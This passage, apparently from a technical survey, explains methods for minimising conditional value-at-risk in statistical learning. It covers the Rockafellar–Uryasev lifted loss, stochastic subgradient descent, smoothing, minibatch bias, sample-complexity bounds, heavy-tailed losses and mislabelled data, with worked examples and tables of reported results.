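The right-hand side is the method's excess risk on the lifted problem. Any upper bound on it, in expectation or with high probability, therefore also bounds the excess CVaR. The method's guarantee must hold for the set of pairs, with Lipschitz constant √(G² + λ²)/τ and loss range B/τ. Guarantees that require smooth or strongly convex losses do not transfer directly, because the lifted loss is neither.

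Before discarding û, the learner can use it to check ŵ by averaging the lifted loss at (ŵ, λû) over fresh records. This average is an unbiased estimate of H(ŵ, λû), which is an upper bound on the CVaR of ŵ.

### A linear program for a fixed sample

For a fixed sample, the learner can minimise the average lifted loss exactly. Rockafellar and Uryasev did this by giving each record its own extra variable a_k and solving

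minimise η + (a₁ + … + a_n)/(nτ)

subject to a_k ≥ 0 and a_k ≥ ℓ(w; z_k) − η for every k.

Lowering any a_k lowers the objective, so at the minimum each a_k equals (ℓ(w; z_k) − η)₊. If the loss is linear in w and the constraints on w are linear inequalities, the problem is a linear program. Absolute error also gives a linear program, with two inequalities per record instead of one. In the toy problem with one record per outcome and τ = 1/3, nτ is 1, so the program minimises η + a₁ + a₂ + a₃. Its solution is w = 2, η = 2 and every a_k = 0.

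Rockafellar and Uryasev tested this program on a three-asset portfolio with a required return of 1.1% a month. They drew between 1,000 and 20,000 returns, using either pseudo-random numbers or a Sobol sequence, which covers the space more evenly. The table gives the percentage error of the estimated minimum CVaR.

| Draws | τ = 0.1, random | τ = 0.1, Sobol | τ = 0.05, random | τ = 0.05, Sobol | τ = 0.01, random | τ = 0.01, Sobol |
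|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.73 | −1.71 | −0.64 | −2.95 | −5.12 | −8.17 |
| 3,000 | −1.92 | −0.41 | 2.56 | −0.69 | −2.89 | −1.39 |
| 5,000 | 1.30 | −0.35 | 0.59 | −0.64 | −1.14 | −1.95 |
| 10,000 | −2.00 | −0.02 | −1.00 | −0.12 | −3.31 | −0.59 |
| 20,000 | −0.98 | −0.06 | 1.11 | −0.12 | 0.24 | −0.57 |

The errors shrink slowly and unevenly with random draws, but they are all below 1% with 10,000 or more draws from the Sobol sequence. The largest errors are at τ = 0.01 with 1,000 draws, where the tail holds only ten draws.

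All the Sobol errors are negative, as are nine of the fifteen random ones. Minimising over a random sample gives too low a value on average, because the solver fits the portfolio and threshold to that sample. The true optimal portfolio and threshold don't depend on the sample, so evaluating them on it gives the right value on average, and the sample minimum can't be higher than the value they give.

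These are errors in the estimated CVaR. The excess risk of the returned portfolios was much smaller. The portfolio furthest from the exact solution came from 5,000 random draws at τ = 0.01 and put 64% into the S&P 500 instead of 45%. Under the normal distribution that generated the draws, its true CVaR is 0.1537, about 0.5% above the minimum of 0.1530.

With 20,000 draws, the program has 20,000 extra variables. Even so, the slowest run took a minute and a half on a 300 MHz Pentium II. For their hedging example, Rockafellar and Uryasev minimised the lifted objective directly with a method for functions with kinks, which needs no extra variables for the scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, adjusting one position took fewer than 100 iterations and adjusting four took 400 to 800.

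### Projected stochastic subgradient descent

Stochastic subgradient descent processes one record at a time, without holding the whole sample in memory. Let s be the step size for w and r the step size for η. Choosing λ is equivalent to choosing the ratio r/s = λ².

```
start with w in W and η in [0, B]
for i = 1, ..., n:
    add w to a running average
    compute the loss ℓ = ℓ(w; z_i) and a subgradient v of it in w
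    if ℓ > η:
        w ← w − s·v/τ
        η ← η + r·(1 − τ)/τ
    else:
        η ← η − r
    move w to the nearest point of W and clip η to [0, B]
return the running average of w
```

Take the toy problem with τ = 1/3, both steps equal to 0.1, and a start at w = 1 and η = 1.5.

1. The first record has outcome 4. The loss is 3, which is above the threshold, and its slope in w is −1. So w rises by 0.1 × 3 to 1.3, and η rises by 0.1 × 2 to 1.7.
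2. The second record has outcome 1. The loss is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so w stays at 1.3 and η falls by 0.1 to 1.6.

A loss above the threshold η raises η by (1 − τ)/τ times the step size, and any other loss lowers it by the step size. These moves cancel on average when a fraction τ of the losses lies above η, so for a fixed model η drifts towards the VaR.

Soma and Yoshida prove a bound for this method using online-to-batch conversion, which turns a regret bound into an excess risk bound. Let f_i be the lifted loss of record i, w* the model with the lowest CVaR, and η* its VaR.

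1. Regret compares the pairs the learner used with any fixed pair, including (w*, η*). So the average of f_i(w_i, η_i) is at most the average of f_i(w*, η*) plus the regret divided by n.
2. The pair (w*, η*) does not depend on the sample, so the expected value of f_i(w*, η*) is H(w*, η*), which is the lowest CVaR.
3. The pair (w_i, η_i) depends only on the first i − 1 records, so record i is a fresh draw for it. The expected value of f_i(w_i, η_i) is therefore the expected value of H(w_i, η_i), which is at least the expected CVaR of w_i.
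4. CVaR is convex in w, so the CVaR of the average model is at most the average of the CVaRs.

Putting these together, the expected excess risk of the averaged model is at most the expected regret divided by n. Gradient descent with the standard step has regret of at most steepness times diameter times √n. For losses in [0, 1], and with the same step for w and η, this gives

expected excess risk ≤ √(D² + 1) × max{√(G² + (1 − τ)²)/τ, 1}/√n.

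In the toy problem, where losses go up to 4, the product of steepness and diameter is 20.4. About 1,700 records therefore bring the guarantee down to 0.5. Any online method with a regret bound can replace gradient descent, since the first three steps do not depend on how the learner chose the pairs.

The third step fails if the learner makes a second pass over the data, because the current pair then depends on the record being processed. Training usually takes many passes, so the theorem does not cover the usual practice.

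### Smoothing the kink

For repeated passes, Soma and Yoshida replace the plus function with one of two smooth functions that lie slightly above it. For a width ε > 0 these are

- the softplus, ε log(1 + exp(x/ε));
- a quadratic, (x + ε)²/(4ε), for x between −ε and ε, with the plus function itself outside that range.

The softplus and the quadratic smoothing both differ most from the plus function at x = 0, by 0.69ε and 0.25ε respectively. The lifted loss divides these differences by τ, so with τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the softplus can raise the loss by up to 0.139 and the quadratic by up to 0.05.

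Soma and Yoshida omit the division by τ and bound the error in CVaR by ε. This bound fails for a model with the same loss on every record. With the softplus and τ = 0.05, that model's smoothed CVaR exceeds its true CVaR by 3.97ε, even after minimising over the threshold. The mistake has little effect because their proof also works with a smaller ε than the one they chose. Reducing ε from 2L² times the step size to 2G²/τ times the step size, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the lifted loss, keeps the step size admissible and brings the corrected error below the bound they used.

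A smaller ε reduces the bias but makes the loss more sharply curved. The softplus has a curvature of up to 1/(4ε), and the lifted loss divides this by τ. For a loss with slope 1 in w, the curvature can reach 500 when ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.05. Gradient methods for smooth functions need steps of at most about 2 divided by the maximum curvature, or 0.004 in this case. If the learner makes ε proportional to τ to keep the bias fixed, the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to τ².

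### Progressive hedging

Rockafellar and Wets published progressive hedging in 1991 for decisions under a finite number of scenarios. The method gives each scenario its own copy of the decision, solves a small problem for each copy in parallel, and averages the results. A multiplier for each copy then penalizes deviating from the average in the same direction again. This works for an expected loss, which is a sum with one term per scenario. CVaR couples the scenarios, so the problem does not split by scenario.

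The threshold formula removes the coupling except for the threshold η, which all scenarios share. Rockafellar (2017), in *Solving Stochastic Programming Problems with Risk Measures by Progressive Hedging*, treats η as one more decision. Each scenario gets its own copy of η and w, and the averaging brings the copies together.

In the toy problem, the method starts again at w = 1 and η = 1.5, with all multipliers at 0. For each scenario, it minimises that scenario's lifted loss plus 5 times the squared distance from the starting pair.

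| Outcome | Copy of w | Copy of η | New price for w | New price for η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The next round starts from the average. Each new multiplier is 10 times the amount by which the copy exceeds the average, and the next problem adds the multiplier times the variable to its objective. The scenario with outcome 4 had a higher w than the others, so its next objective includes the extra term 2w.

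If the losses are convex and a solution exists, the copies converge to a single best model and to one of its best thresholds. The method also handles decisions in several stages, where later choices may depend on what has happened. The threshold belongs to the first stage because it must be the same in every scenario. The convergence theorem gives no rate and covers only the listed scenarios. If those are a sample, bounding the excess risk on the population requires a separate argument.

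### Averaging the worst losses in a minibatch

A common shortcut avoids the threshold by drawing a small batch of records for each gradient step and minimizing the mean of the worst fraction τ of their losses. This mean is the batch's CVaR, which on average underestimates the population's CVaR.

The ten losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 show how large the bias can be. Their CVaR at τ = 0.2 is 7.5. The table gives the expected CVaR of a batch of independent draws from them.

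| Batch size | Losses averaged | Expected batch CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6.32 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.77 |
| 100 | 20 | 7.34 |
| Population | | 7.5 |

The batch CVaR is the minimum of the batch's average lifted loss over all thresholds. Choosing the threshold separately for each batch lowers the average batch CVaR, as in the portfolio test.

The bias can change which model looks better. A model that loses 7 on every record has a CVaR of 7, which is lower than the 7.5 of the model with these ten losses. But with batches of ten, the expected batch CVaR is 7 for the constant model and 6.77 for the other, so minimising it selects the wrong model. With batches of 100, minimising it selects the right one.

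With a fixed threshold, the average lifted loss has no such bias, even for a single record. At η = 4, the lifted loss is 4 for eight of the ten cases, 14 for the loss of 6 and 29 for the loss of 9, so the mean is 7.5. However, the updates are noisy. If the threshold is at the VaR and τ = 0.05, a batch of 32 records contains none above the threshold about 19% of the time, and that step does not update the model, whereas averaging the worst losses updates it on every step.

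### Evidence from experiments

Soma and Yoshida compared stochastic gradient descent on the mean loss, the minibatch shortcut, and gradient descent on the smoothed lifted loss. They fitted linear and logistic regression to scikit-learn datasets and to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They ran each method for 100 passes over the data with batches of 512, and chose its step size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from nine combinations.

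On the validation data, training with the lifted loss gave a much lower CVaR than training with the mean loss, but only a slightly lower one than the shortcut. The shortcut's bias was probably small, since a batch of 512 has about 26 records in its worst 5%. The lifted method's mean loss was often comparable to that of ordinary training, and its accuracy on classification tasks tended to be higher. Soma and Yoshida chose the settings with the lowest mean loss on the validation data, so these results probably understate what tuning for CVaR could achieve. They also reported results on the same data, with no separate test set.

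Meng and Gower changed the step itself. An ordinary subgradient step treats the lifted loss as a straight line, even past the point where the loss drops below the threshold and the line no longer applies. Their method makes only the original loss linear and keeps the plus function. The update replaces 1/τ with

m = min{ 1/τ, (ℓ − η + r)₊/(s‖v‖² + r) },

so that w moves by −smv and η by r(m − 1).

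With both step sizes at 0.1, Meng and Gower's method gives the same first update as the subgradient update computed by hand above, because m is at its cap of 3. With both at 1, the subgradient step moves w from 1 to 4, the worst possible guess for outcome 0, and η to 3.5. Meng and Gower's step, with m = 1.25, moves w to 2.25 and η to 1.75. The loss on the record is then also 1.75, so the step stops exactly where the loss meets the threshold. This explains why their method tolerated larger step sizes in the tests at τ = 0.05. They concluded that both methods can perform similarly when the step size is well chosen.

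Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*, address the kink and the wasted records together. With a small τ, most records lie below the threshold and contribute nothing to the model's gradient, though computing their losses still takes time. Their method, EASIEST, keeps a weight for each record, as in the reweighting form of CVaR, and alternates between two stages:

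1. It minimises a softplus version of the lifted objective over the model and the threshold. The softplus for each record is shifted according to the record's current weight, so the smoothing adapts as the weights change.
2. It raises the weights of records with losses above the threshold and lowers the others. It then draws records in proportion to their weights, so later rounds concentrate on the tail.

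One test trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on 20,000 artificial records with 85 features. The table shows how many times each method evaluated the objective and its subgradient to come within 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ of the minimum. Shor's r-algorithm is an older method for functions with kinks. The quadratic variant changes how EASIEST measures the distance between old and new weights. The baseline takes subgradient steps on CVaR with an adaptive step size.

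| Method | τ = 0.1: 10⁻³ | τ = 0.1: 10⁻⁵ | τ = 0.05: 10⁻³ | τ = 0.05: 10⁻⁵ | τ = 0.02: 10⁻³ | τ = 0.02: 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASIEST | 113 | 423 | 196 | 722 | 71 | 602 |
| Shor's r-algorithm | 308 | 659 | 450 | 791 | 473 | 762 |
| Quadratic variant | 137 | 494 | 208 | 790 | 510 | not reached |
| Baseline | 1,454 | not reached | 616 | not reached | 880 | not reached |

At τ = 0.02, EASIEST reached a gap of 10⁻⁶ with fewer loss evaluations on single records than the r-algorithm (3.8 million versus 16.2 million), but with more gradient evaluations (0.65 million versus 0.32 million). The r-algorithm therefore needs less compute when gradient evaluations account for most of the work. The gaps at τ = 0.02 are less certain, because the solver that supplied the reference minimum did not confirm that this minimum was optimal.

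In a second test, Asness and colleagues compared EASIEST with the minibatch shortcut at τ = 0.05, using random batches of 500 to 1,000 records. They used the same constant step for both methods and averaged ten runs. EASIEST ended closer to the minimum at every batch size, but each of its iterations needed more loss and gradient evaluations, so comparing the methods by iteration favors EASIEST.

The weights in EASIEST never reach exactly zero. The quadratic variant can set a weight to zero, and a learner that samples by weight then never draws that record again. On a portfolio problem with 100 assets, 100,000 scenarios and τ = 0.01, this version stopped 0.023 above the minimum, while EASIEST came within 10⁻⁸ of it.

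Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, applies the lift to groups of records from different environments, such as hospitals or city districts. The aim is to predict well when an environment shifts. Ordinary anchor regression squares the mean residual in each environment and penalises the average of these squares. Londschien replaces the average with the CVaR, so the penalty concentrates on the environments with the largest shifts. For a linear model, the objective is still jointly convex in the coefficients and the threshold. The solver smooths the objective with a softplus and shrinks the softplus width during the run.

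Here a single record no longer yields an unbiased lifted loss, because the quantity whose tail CVaR averages is itself the square of an average. If an environment's residuals have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared mean of 32 of them has an expected value of 1/32 instead of 0. Subtracting an estimate of this excess corrects the squared mean, but the plus function then turns the remaining noise into a new upward bias. Londschien notes that the correction cannot remove this bias, but that larger batches reduce it.

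Londschien fitted linear models, boosted trees and a neural network to predict the cost of New York taxi trips on a log scale, with 261 pickup zones as the environments. The training data were about 6 million trips from July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For all three types of model, lowering τ and the penalty weight together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the mean error stayed similar. Londschien matched the models by their mean error on the April data, which a practitioner would not have had when choosing the settings.

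### Thresholds that stop the model

While every loss is below the threshold, only the threshold moves, as with the loss w²/2 earlier. This often happens at the start of training. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on each record. If the threshold starts at 10 and falls by 0.001 per record, the model does not change for the first 7,700 records.

Smoothing doesn't solve this, because the weight that the softplus gives a record below the threshold shrinks exponentially with distance. With τ = 0.05, the gradient of a record 10ε below the threshold is multiplied by about 0.0009, compared with about 20 for a record 10ε above it.

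The threshold η can lag behind falling losses even if it starts in the right place. Suppose every record has the same loss |w|, with w starting at 50 and η at 49.9. Let τ = 0.05 and let both step sizes be 0.1. The first record moves w to 48 and pushes η up to 51.8. The next 39 records only lower η, until it reaches 47.9 and the cycle repeats. Each cycle of 40 records lowers w by 2. Since all losses are equal, CVaR equals the mean, and ordinary descent on the mean with the same step size would have lowered w by 4 over those 40 records.

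For this loss, the lifted method moves at r/(r + s) times the speed of ordinary descent. If the step for η is a hundredth of the step for w, the lifted method is about 100 times slower. The lifted objective also overstates the CVaR during the waiting periods. Right after the first record, for example, the objective is 51.8 and the CVaR is 48. To track progress, a learner should therefore recompute the best threshold before reading off the CVaR.

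Several remedies are available:

- **Starting from the data.** The learner can compute the losses of the starting model on a few hundred records and set η to their VaR.
- **Warming up.** Londschien trained the neural network on squared error for 5 passes before switching to the CVaR objective for 25. If the threshold exists during the warm-up, the learner has to reset it afterwards, because the losses will have fallen.
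- **Solving for the threshold.** The inner stage of EASIEST computes the best threshold for the current model before each model step. If the learner does this on a small batch alone, the minibatch bias comes back.

When the threshold is too low, every record counts 20 times at τ = 0.05, so the learner is in effect minimising the mean loss with a step 20 times as large, which can move the model far from a good solution. This usually ends sooner than when the threshold is too high, because each record above the threshold raises it by 19 times the step size. Weight decay can prolong the problem by pulling the threshold towards zero, which is a reason to exempt the threshold from it, as Londschien did.

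## What the reduction costs when the tail is small

At the best scale, the standard guarantee for gradient descent on the lifted loss is (GD + B)/(τ√n). The worst fraction τ of n records contains about nτ records, and averaging that many bounded numbers usually gives an error of order 1/√(nτ). With n = 100,000, τ = 0.01 and GD = B = 1, the first rate is 0.63 and the second is 0.03, ignoring constants. The CVaRs of any two models in this example differ by at most 1, so we learn little about the returned model from a guarantee of 0.63.

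The numerator GD + B accounts for a factor of 2 between these numbers. The other factor is 1/√τ, which is 10 here, so the same guarantee requires 1/τ = 100 times as much data. Reducing the guarantee to 0.1 takes 4 million records under the generic bound, but would take 40,000 under (GD + B)/√(nτ).

### Typical slopes and the largest slope

The regret bound for gradient descent contains the sum of the squared slopes, so a learner only has to control their average. Suppose a fraction p of the losses exceeds the current threshold. The mean squared length of the subgradient is then at most

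p(G² + λ²(1 − τ)²)/τ² + (1 − p)λ².

If p equals τ, as it does at the VaR of a continuous loss, this simplifies to (G² + λ²(1 − τ))/τ. With G = λ = 1 and τ = 0.01, that is 199, while the squared norm of the longest possible subgradient is 19,801. If p stayed at τ for the whole run, the guarantee would fall from 0.63 to 0.063.

However, p does not stay at τ. A run that starts at η = 0 begins with every positive loss above the threshold, where the mean square is close to the worst case. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the worst case at every step and find that the number of records needed grows as 1/τ². Soma and Yoshida treat τ as a constant, so their main rate of GD/√n does not show the dependence on τ. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) describes a related problem. The variance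 of the gradient typically grows as the tail shrinks, so methods that control it with larger samples need much more computation than they do for the mean.

### Counting the losses above the threshold

The threshold's own movement limits how often losses can exceed it. Let N be the number of records in a run whose loss exceeds the current threshold, and let r be the step size for η. Since each of these records raises η by r(1 − τ)/τ and every other record lowers it by r, η moves by r(N/τ − n) over the run. A rise can start only below B, because no loss is larger than B, so η never ends more than r(1 − τ)/τ above B. If η starts at 0 or higher, then

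N ≤ nτ + Bτ/r + 1.

This holds for every sequence of losses, however the model changes in the meantime. With r = B√(τ/n), the middle term is √(nτ). In the example, at most 1,032 of the 100,000 losses exceed the threshold, compared with nτ = 1,000, so starting the threshold too low adds only a few dozen.

The squared slopes in w then add up to at most NG²/τ², which is about nG²/τ instead of nG²/τ². Choosing the step s = D√(τ/n)/G for the model and adding the regret bounds for w and η gives

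expected excess risk ≤ (GD + B)/√(nτ), plus terms of order 1/(nτ).

In the example, the full sum is 0.064. Both step sizes are 1/√τ times their worst-case values, and their ratio is still GB/D. Gradient descent on the lifted loss can therefore reach the faster rate. The extra factor of 1/√τ arises because the analysis describes the lifted loss only by its largest slope.

The count holds only if the clip at B is dropped from the earlier procedure. If every loss equals B, a clipped threshold alternates between B and B − r. Every second record's loss then exceeds it, and the model takes steps of up to sG/τ on half the data. Without the clip, about one in a hundred does. The clip at 0 is harmless because it only raises η. Like Soma and Yoshida's theorem, the argument covers a single pass over fresh records.

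A method that takes only a Lipschitz constant as input still has the full factor of 1/τ in its bound. Mansouri uses such a method for convex losses and lists sharpening the non-privacy part of his bound as future work.

### Why nτ is the right sample size

For one fixed model, Mansouri proves that the CVaR of n records lies within CB√(u/(nτ)) of the true CVaR with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−u), for a universal constant C and every u ≥ 1. At the best threshold η, the mean of (L − η)₊ is τ(CVaR − η), which is at most τB. Since (L − η)₊ lies between 0 and B, its variance is at most τB². Its average over n records therefore has a standard deviation of at most B√(τ/n), and dividing by τ gives B/√(nτ). Hoeffding's inequality gives the larger B/(τ√n) because it uses only the range B/τ of the lifted loss.

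With M candidate models, the error is B√(log(2M)/(nτ)) up to a constant factor, and Mansouri shows that no method improves on this by more than a constant factor. An earlier bound by Curi and colleagues has 1/τ outside the root. For 1,000 models in the running example, the two expressions give 0.087 and 0.87, ignoring constant factors.

A better estimator would not help, as an example with two populations shows. In the first, the loss is 1 with probability 0.5% and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR at τ = 0.01 is 0.5. In the second, the probability is 0.52% and the CVaR is 0.52. A sample of 100,000 contains about 500 losses of 1 from the first population or 520 from the second, each with a standard deviation of about 22. Because the sample is often not enough to distinguish the populations, any estimator will often have an error of about 0.01 or more for at least one of them.

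Mansouri's tail embedding extends this from estimating a number to learning a model, by placing an ordinary learning problem inside a CVaR problem. Suppose the ordinary problem is to guess an outcome of 0, 1 or 4, where w = 1 has the lowest mean loss, 4/3. In the CVaR problem, a record is active with probability τ = 0.01, in which case it carries one of the three outcomes at random. Otherwise it is a dummy, on which every model has a loss of 0.

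Let a be the loss on an active record. For a threshold η ≥ 0, dummies contribute nothing to the plus function, and the probability τ of being active cancels the 1/τ in the formula:

H(w, η) = η + E[(a − η)₊] = E[max(a, η)] ≥ E[a].

Equality holds at η = 0. For η < 0, H equals E[a] + |η|(1 − τ)/τ, so it is larger than E[a]. The CVaR of each guess on the new records is therefore its mean loss on the original problem, and minimising CVaR minimises that mean loss. For example, the guess w = 1 has a CVaR of 4/3. Only about 1,000 of 100,000 records contain any information about which guess is best.

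A good CVaR learner would therefore also give a good ordinary learner on few records. Someone with 4nτ ordinary records, here 4,000, can make each of n slots active with probability τ, put the next ordinary record into each active slot and a dummy into each of the others, and run the CVaR learner on the result. About 1,000 slots are active, with a standard deviation of 31, so the ordinary records practically never run out.

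Learning from m records with convex losses has a known worst-case excess risk of order R/√m, where R is the smaller of B and GD. CVaR learning then has a worst-case excess risk of order R/√(nτ), even when the best threshold is known to be 0. This matches gradient descent's bound of (GD + B)/√(nτ) up to a constant when B and GD are similar. In the earlier example with GD = 20 and B = 100, the numerators are 20 and 120, so a gap remains between the two bounds.

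These are worst cases over all distributions. Futami and Fujisawa measured the gap between a model's CVaR on its training sample and on the population. Over 20 repetitions, the gap shrank as the sample grew but did not consistently grow as the tail became smaller.

### Methods built on the reweighting form

Levy and colleagues analyse the minibatch shortcut, which follows the gradient of each batch's CVaR and needs no threshold. They prove that the batch CVaR underestimates the population CVaR by at most a constant times B/√(τb), where b is the batch size. This bias is of order 1/b if the losses are spread evenly enough around VaR. In the worst case, using a large batch at every step removes the bias but requires many records.

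Their remedy is multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines small batches with an occasional large one. Suppose the smallest batch has 100 records and the largest 12,800. At each step the method does the following:

1. It draws a random level, 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on up to 7, and doubles the batch of 100 that many times.
2. It computes the CVaR gradient on the first 100 records.
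3. It computes the CVaR gradient on the whole batch, subtracts the average of the gradients on its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of the level.
4. It adds this correction to the gradient from the first 100.

With the corrections, the gradient for 100 records equals the one for 12,800 in expectation, though a step uses only 800 records on average. Reaching an excess risk of ε then takes on the order of (GD + B)²/(τε²) records, times a squared logarithm. Levy and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (GD)²/(τε²), which holds for a single parameter and even if each record reveals its entire loss function.

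The table compares the bounds without their constants, for GD = B = 1, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. N is now the size of a fixed dataset, here a million records. The last row uses the number of losses above the threshold.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full-data subgradient descent | N(GD)²/ε² | 100 million |
| Curi and colleagues' adaptive sampler | N log N/ε² | 1.4 billion |
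| Lifted loss, largest slope at every step | ((GD)² + B²)/(τ²ε²) | 2 million |
| Batch CVaR, no further assumptions | (GD)²B²/(τε⁴) | 1 million |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | (GD + B)²/(τε²), times log²(B²/(τε²)) | 3.4 million |
| Lifted loss, counted slopes | (GD + B)²/(τε²) | 40,000 |

The squared logarithm is 85 in this example, which cancels nearly all of the gain of 1/τ = 100. In experiments by Levy and colleagues, the multilevel method was also slower than batches of a well-chosen size, because its gradients were too noisy. They trained linear classifiers with CVaR and two related objectives, using features from pretrained networks for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Batches of 50 to 5,000 records all needed about the same total work to get within 2% of the best value, while using the full data took 9 to 16 times as much for the digits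 and 27 to 36 times as much for ImageNet. The bias of the batches did little harm because the models that minimise the batch objective were closer to the true minimisers than the bounds suggest.

Curi and colleagues' sampler raises a record's weight when its loss is high, and the learner takes ordinary gradient steps on the records drawn, so the steps never carry the factor 1/τ. Their guarantee has an optimisation error of order √(N log N/T) after T draws, so T must be much larger than N before the guarantee is useful. It also has a sampling error with 1/τ outside the square root. This factor is an artefact of their concentration bound, and for finite classes Mansouri's bound reduces the sampling error to 1/√(Nτ), but the optimisation error remains.

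The sampler did better in experiments than its guarantee suggests. It needed 7 passes over the data to bring neural networks to 85% training accuracy, compared with 9 for training on the mean and 21 for a smoothed CVaR loss. Plain stochastic descent on the lifted loss never got past 70%. Both CVaR losses usually caused numerical overflow at the learning rates used for the mean, so they needed much smaller steps.

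Later work aims to minimise the objective exactly on a fixed dataset. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023) covers a family of risks that includes CVaR and uses gradient estimates whose bias and variance vanish during the run. *Drago* (2024) adds a penalty on uneven weights and seeks a linear rate for any positive penalty, meaning that the optimisation error shrinks by a constant factor per pass. Faster optimisation does not reduce the sampling error, which is of order 1/√(nτ).

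### Losses without an upper bound

All of these rates assume losses in [0, B]. Mulumudi and colleagues replace this with a moment condition: E[ℓ^(1+a)] ≤ M for some a between 0 and 1. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail of the losses can be. For a class of models with complexity d (its pseudo-dimension), they bound the excess CVaR of the sample minimiser by a constant times

(1/τ) · M^(1/(1+a)) · ((d log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(a/(1+a))

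with probability 1 − δ, and they give a lower bound with the same dependence on n and τ.

Although the 1/τ is outside the power here, the rate agrees with the evidence for nτ once the size of the losses is taken into account. Under the moment condition, a loss that occurs with probability τ can be as large as K = (M/τ)^(1/(1+a)). In terms of K, the rate is K · (nτ)^(−a/(1+a)), leaving out d and the logarithms. With a = 1, M = 1, τ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, K is 10 and the error is 0.32, or 3% of K. With a = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, K is 21.5 and the error is 2.15, or 10% of K. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data for a = 1 and 8 times as much for a = 0.5.

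The stated dependence on δ is too optimistic for an ordinary sample CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues also give a bound for one fixed model, which with a = 0.5, M = 1 and δ = 0.001 limits the overestimate to 8.5 in the example. A loss that is 135,720 with probability 2 in 100 million, and 0 otherwise, satisfies the moment condition and has a true CVaR of 0.27. With probability 0.002, twice the allowed δ, the sample contains one of these large losses, which makes the sample CVaR at least 135.7. The rate in n is still right on average, but a high-confidence guarantee needs an estimator that limits extreme losses. Mulumudi and colleagues analyse one that truncates losses at (Mn)^(1/(1+a)).

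### Corrupted records

Truncation at that level does not protect against records that someone has replaced. Mulumudi and colleagues handle this case with a more robust estimator built on the lifted loss. It splits the sample into blocks, averages the capped excess (ℓ − η)₊ within each block, and takes the median of the block averages. The learner then minimises the resulting estimate over the model and the threshold together. A corrupted record can distort only its own block's average, so the median remains reliable as long as only a minority of blocks are corrupted.

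If a fraction ε of the records is corrupt, the error bound gains a term of order (Mε)^(a/(1+a))/τ, which does not shrink with more data. With a = 1, M = 1, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1%, this term is about 3.2. No estimator can remove it, because corrupt records can look exactly like genuine losses that the moment condition allows. For example, the condition allows a genuine loss of 31.6 with probability 0.1%, which adds 0.001 × 31.6/0.01 ≈ 3.2 to the CVaR.

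The estimator can lose the convexity that made the lift attractive, because capping a convex loss or taking a median of convex functions can produce a non-convex function. The known way to compute the estimator is to compare candidate models from a fine grid, which Mulumudi and colleagues call feasible only in low dimensions. Holland and Haress's method is a practical compromise, because it uses a robust CVaR estimate only to choose among models that are already trained.

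### Unstable choices

A small error in the estimated CVaR can still change which model is selected. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two models, one with a lower CVaR than the other, and show that with probability of order at least n^(−a), up to logarithms, changing a single record in the sample reverses which model has the lower estimated CVaR. For a = 0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces this bound only by a factor of ten. The losses in their construction change with n, so the result does not describe one fixed problem with a growing sample.

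Heavy tails destabilise both the sample mean and the sample CVaR, but CVaR is more sensitive when τ is small. To move the sample risk by Δ, a single record needs a loss of about Δn for the mean but only about Δnτ for CVaR. If the chance of a loss above t falls as t^(−1.5) and τ = 0.01, a record large enough to cause this shift, which can change the model chosen, is 1,000 times as likely under CVaR, as long as both chances are small.

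The threshold can be unstable too. If the losses have little probability near VaR, a slight change in the distribution can make the best threshold jump, as it does between 4 and 6 for the ten losses at τ = 0.2. If the losses are strongly convex with constant μ, CVaR is too, and a change in the data that moves the CVaR of every model by at most κ moves the best model by at most 2√(κ/μ), however far the threshold jumps. Mulumudi and colleagues therefore go too far, for such losses, in concluding that the chosen model is stable only when the threshold is.

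### Outliers and mislabelled examples

A common objection to CVaR is that the worst cases in real data are often bad data. With τ = 0.01, CVaR gives each of the worst 1% of cases 100 times its weight in the mean. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the model predicts the correct ones well, those cases are all labelling errors.

Suppose a two-class classifier is trained on data in which 1% of the labels are wrong, and it cannot distinguish them from the correct ones. It gives the true class probability q on every example, so its logarithmic loss is −log q on a correct label and −log(1 − q) on a wrong one. When q is above 1/2, the wrong labels have the larger loss, so they fill the tail first and make up a fraction 0.01/τ of it. CVaR is lowest when 1 − q equals that fraction.

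| Tail mass τ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best q | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At τ = 0.02 and below, the best classifier under CVaR predicts 50% for every example. Curi and colleagues observed much the same on real data. Logistic models trained on the lifted loss had a lower CVaR than those trained with other methods, but their predictions were close to uniform and their accuracy was poor. Because the optimiser did lower CVaR, they attributed the poor accuracy to the objective.

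One reply is to choose τ well above the expected rate of bad labels. At τ = 0.1, the classifier in the table is only somewhat underconfident. Another is that a large loss does not prove a label is wrong. Levy and colleagues' digits experiment mixed 600 typed digits into 60,000 handwritten ones. A rule that discards the hardest 1% of records could have thrown out the typed digits, which were correctly labelled. Training on the robust objectives instead cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27%. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points, but average accuracy fell by about 1 point and the average loss rose by up to 10%. Levy and colleagues found the benefits mainly in continuous measures such as the logarithmic loss.

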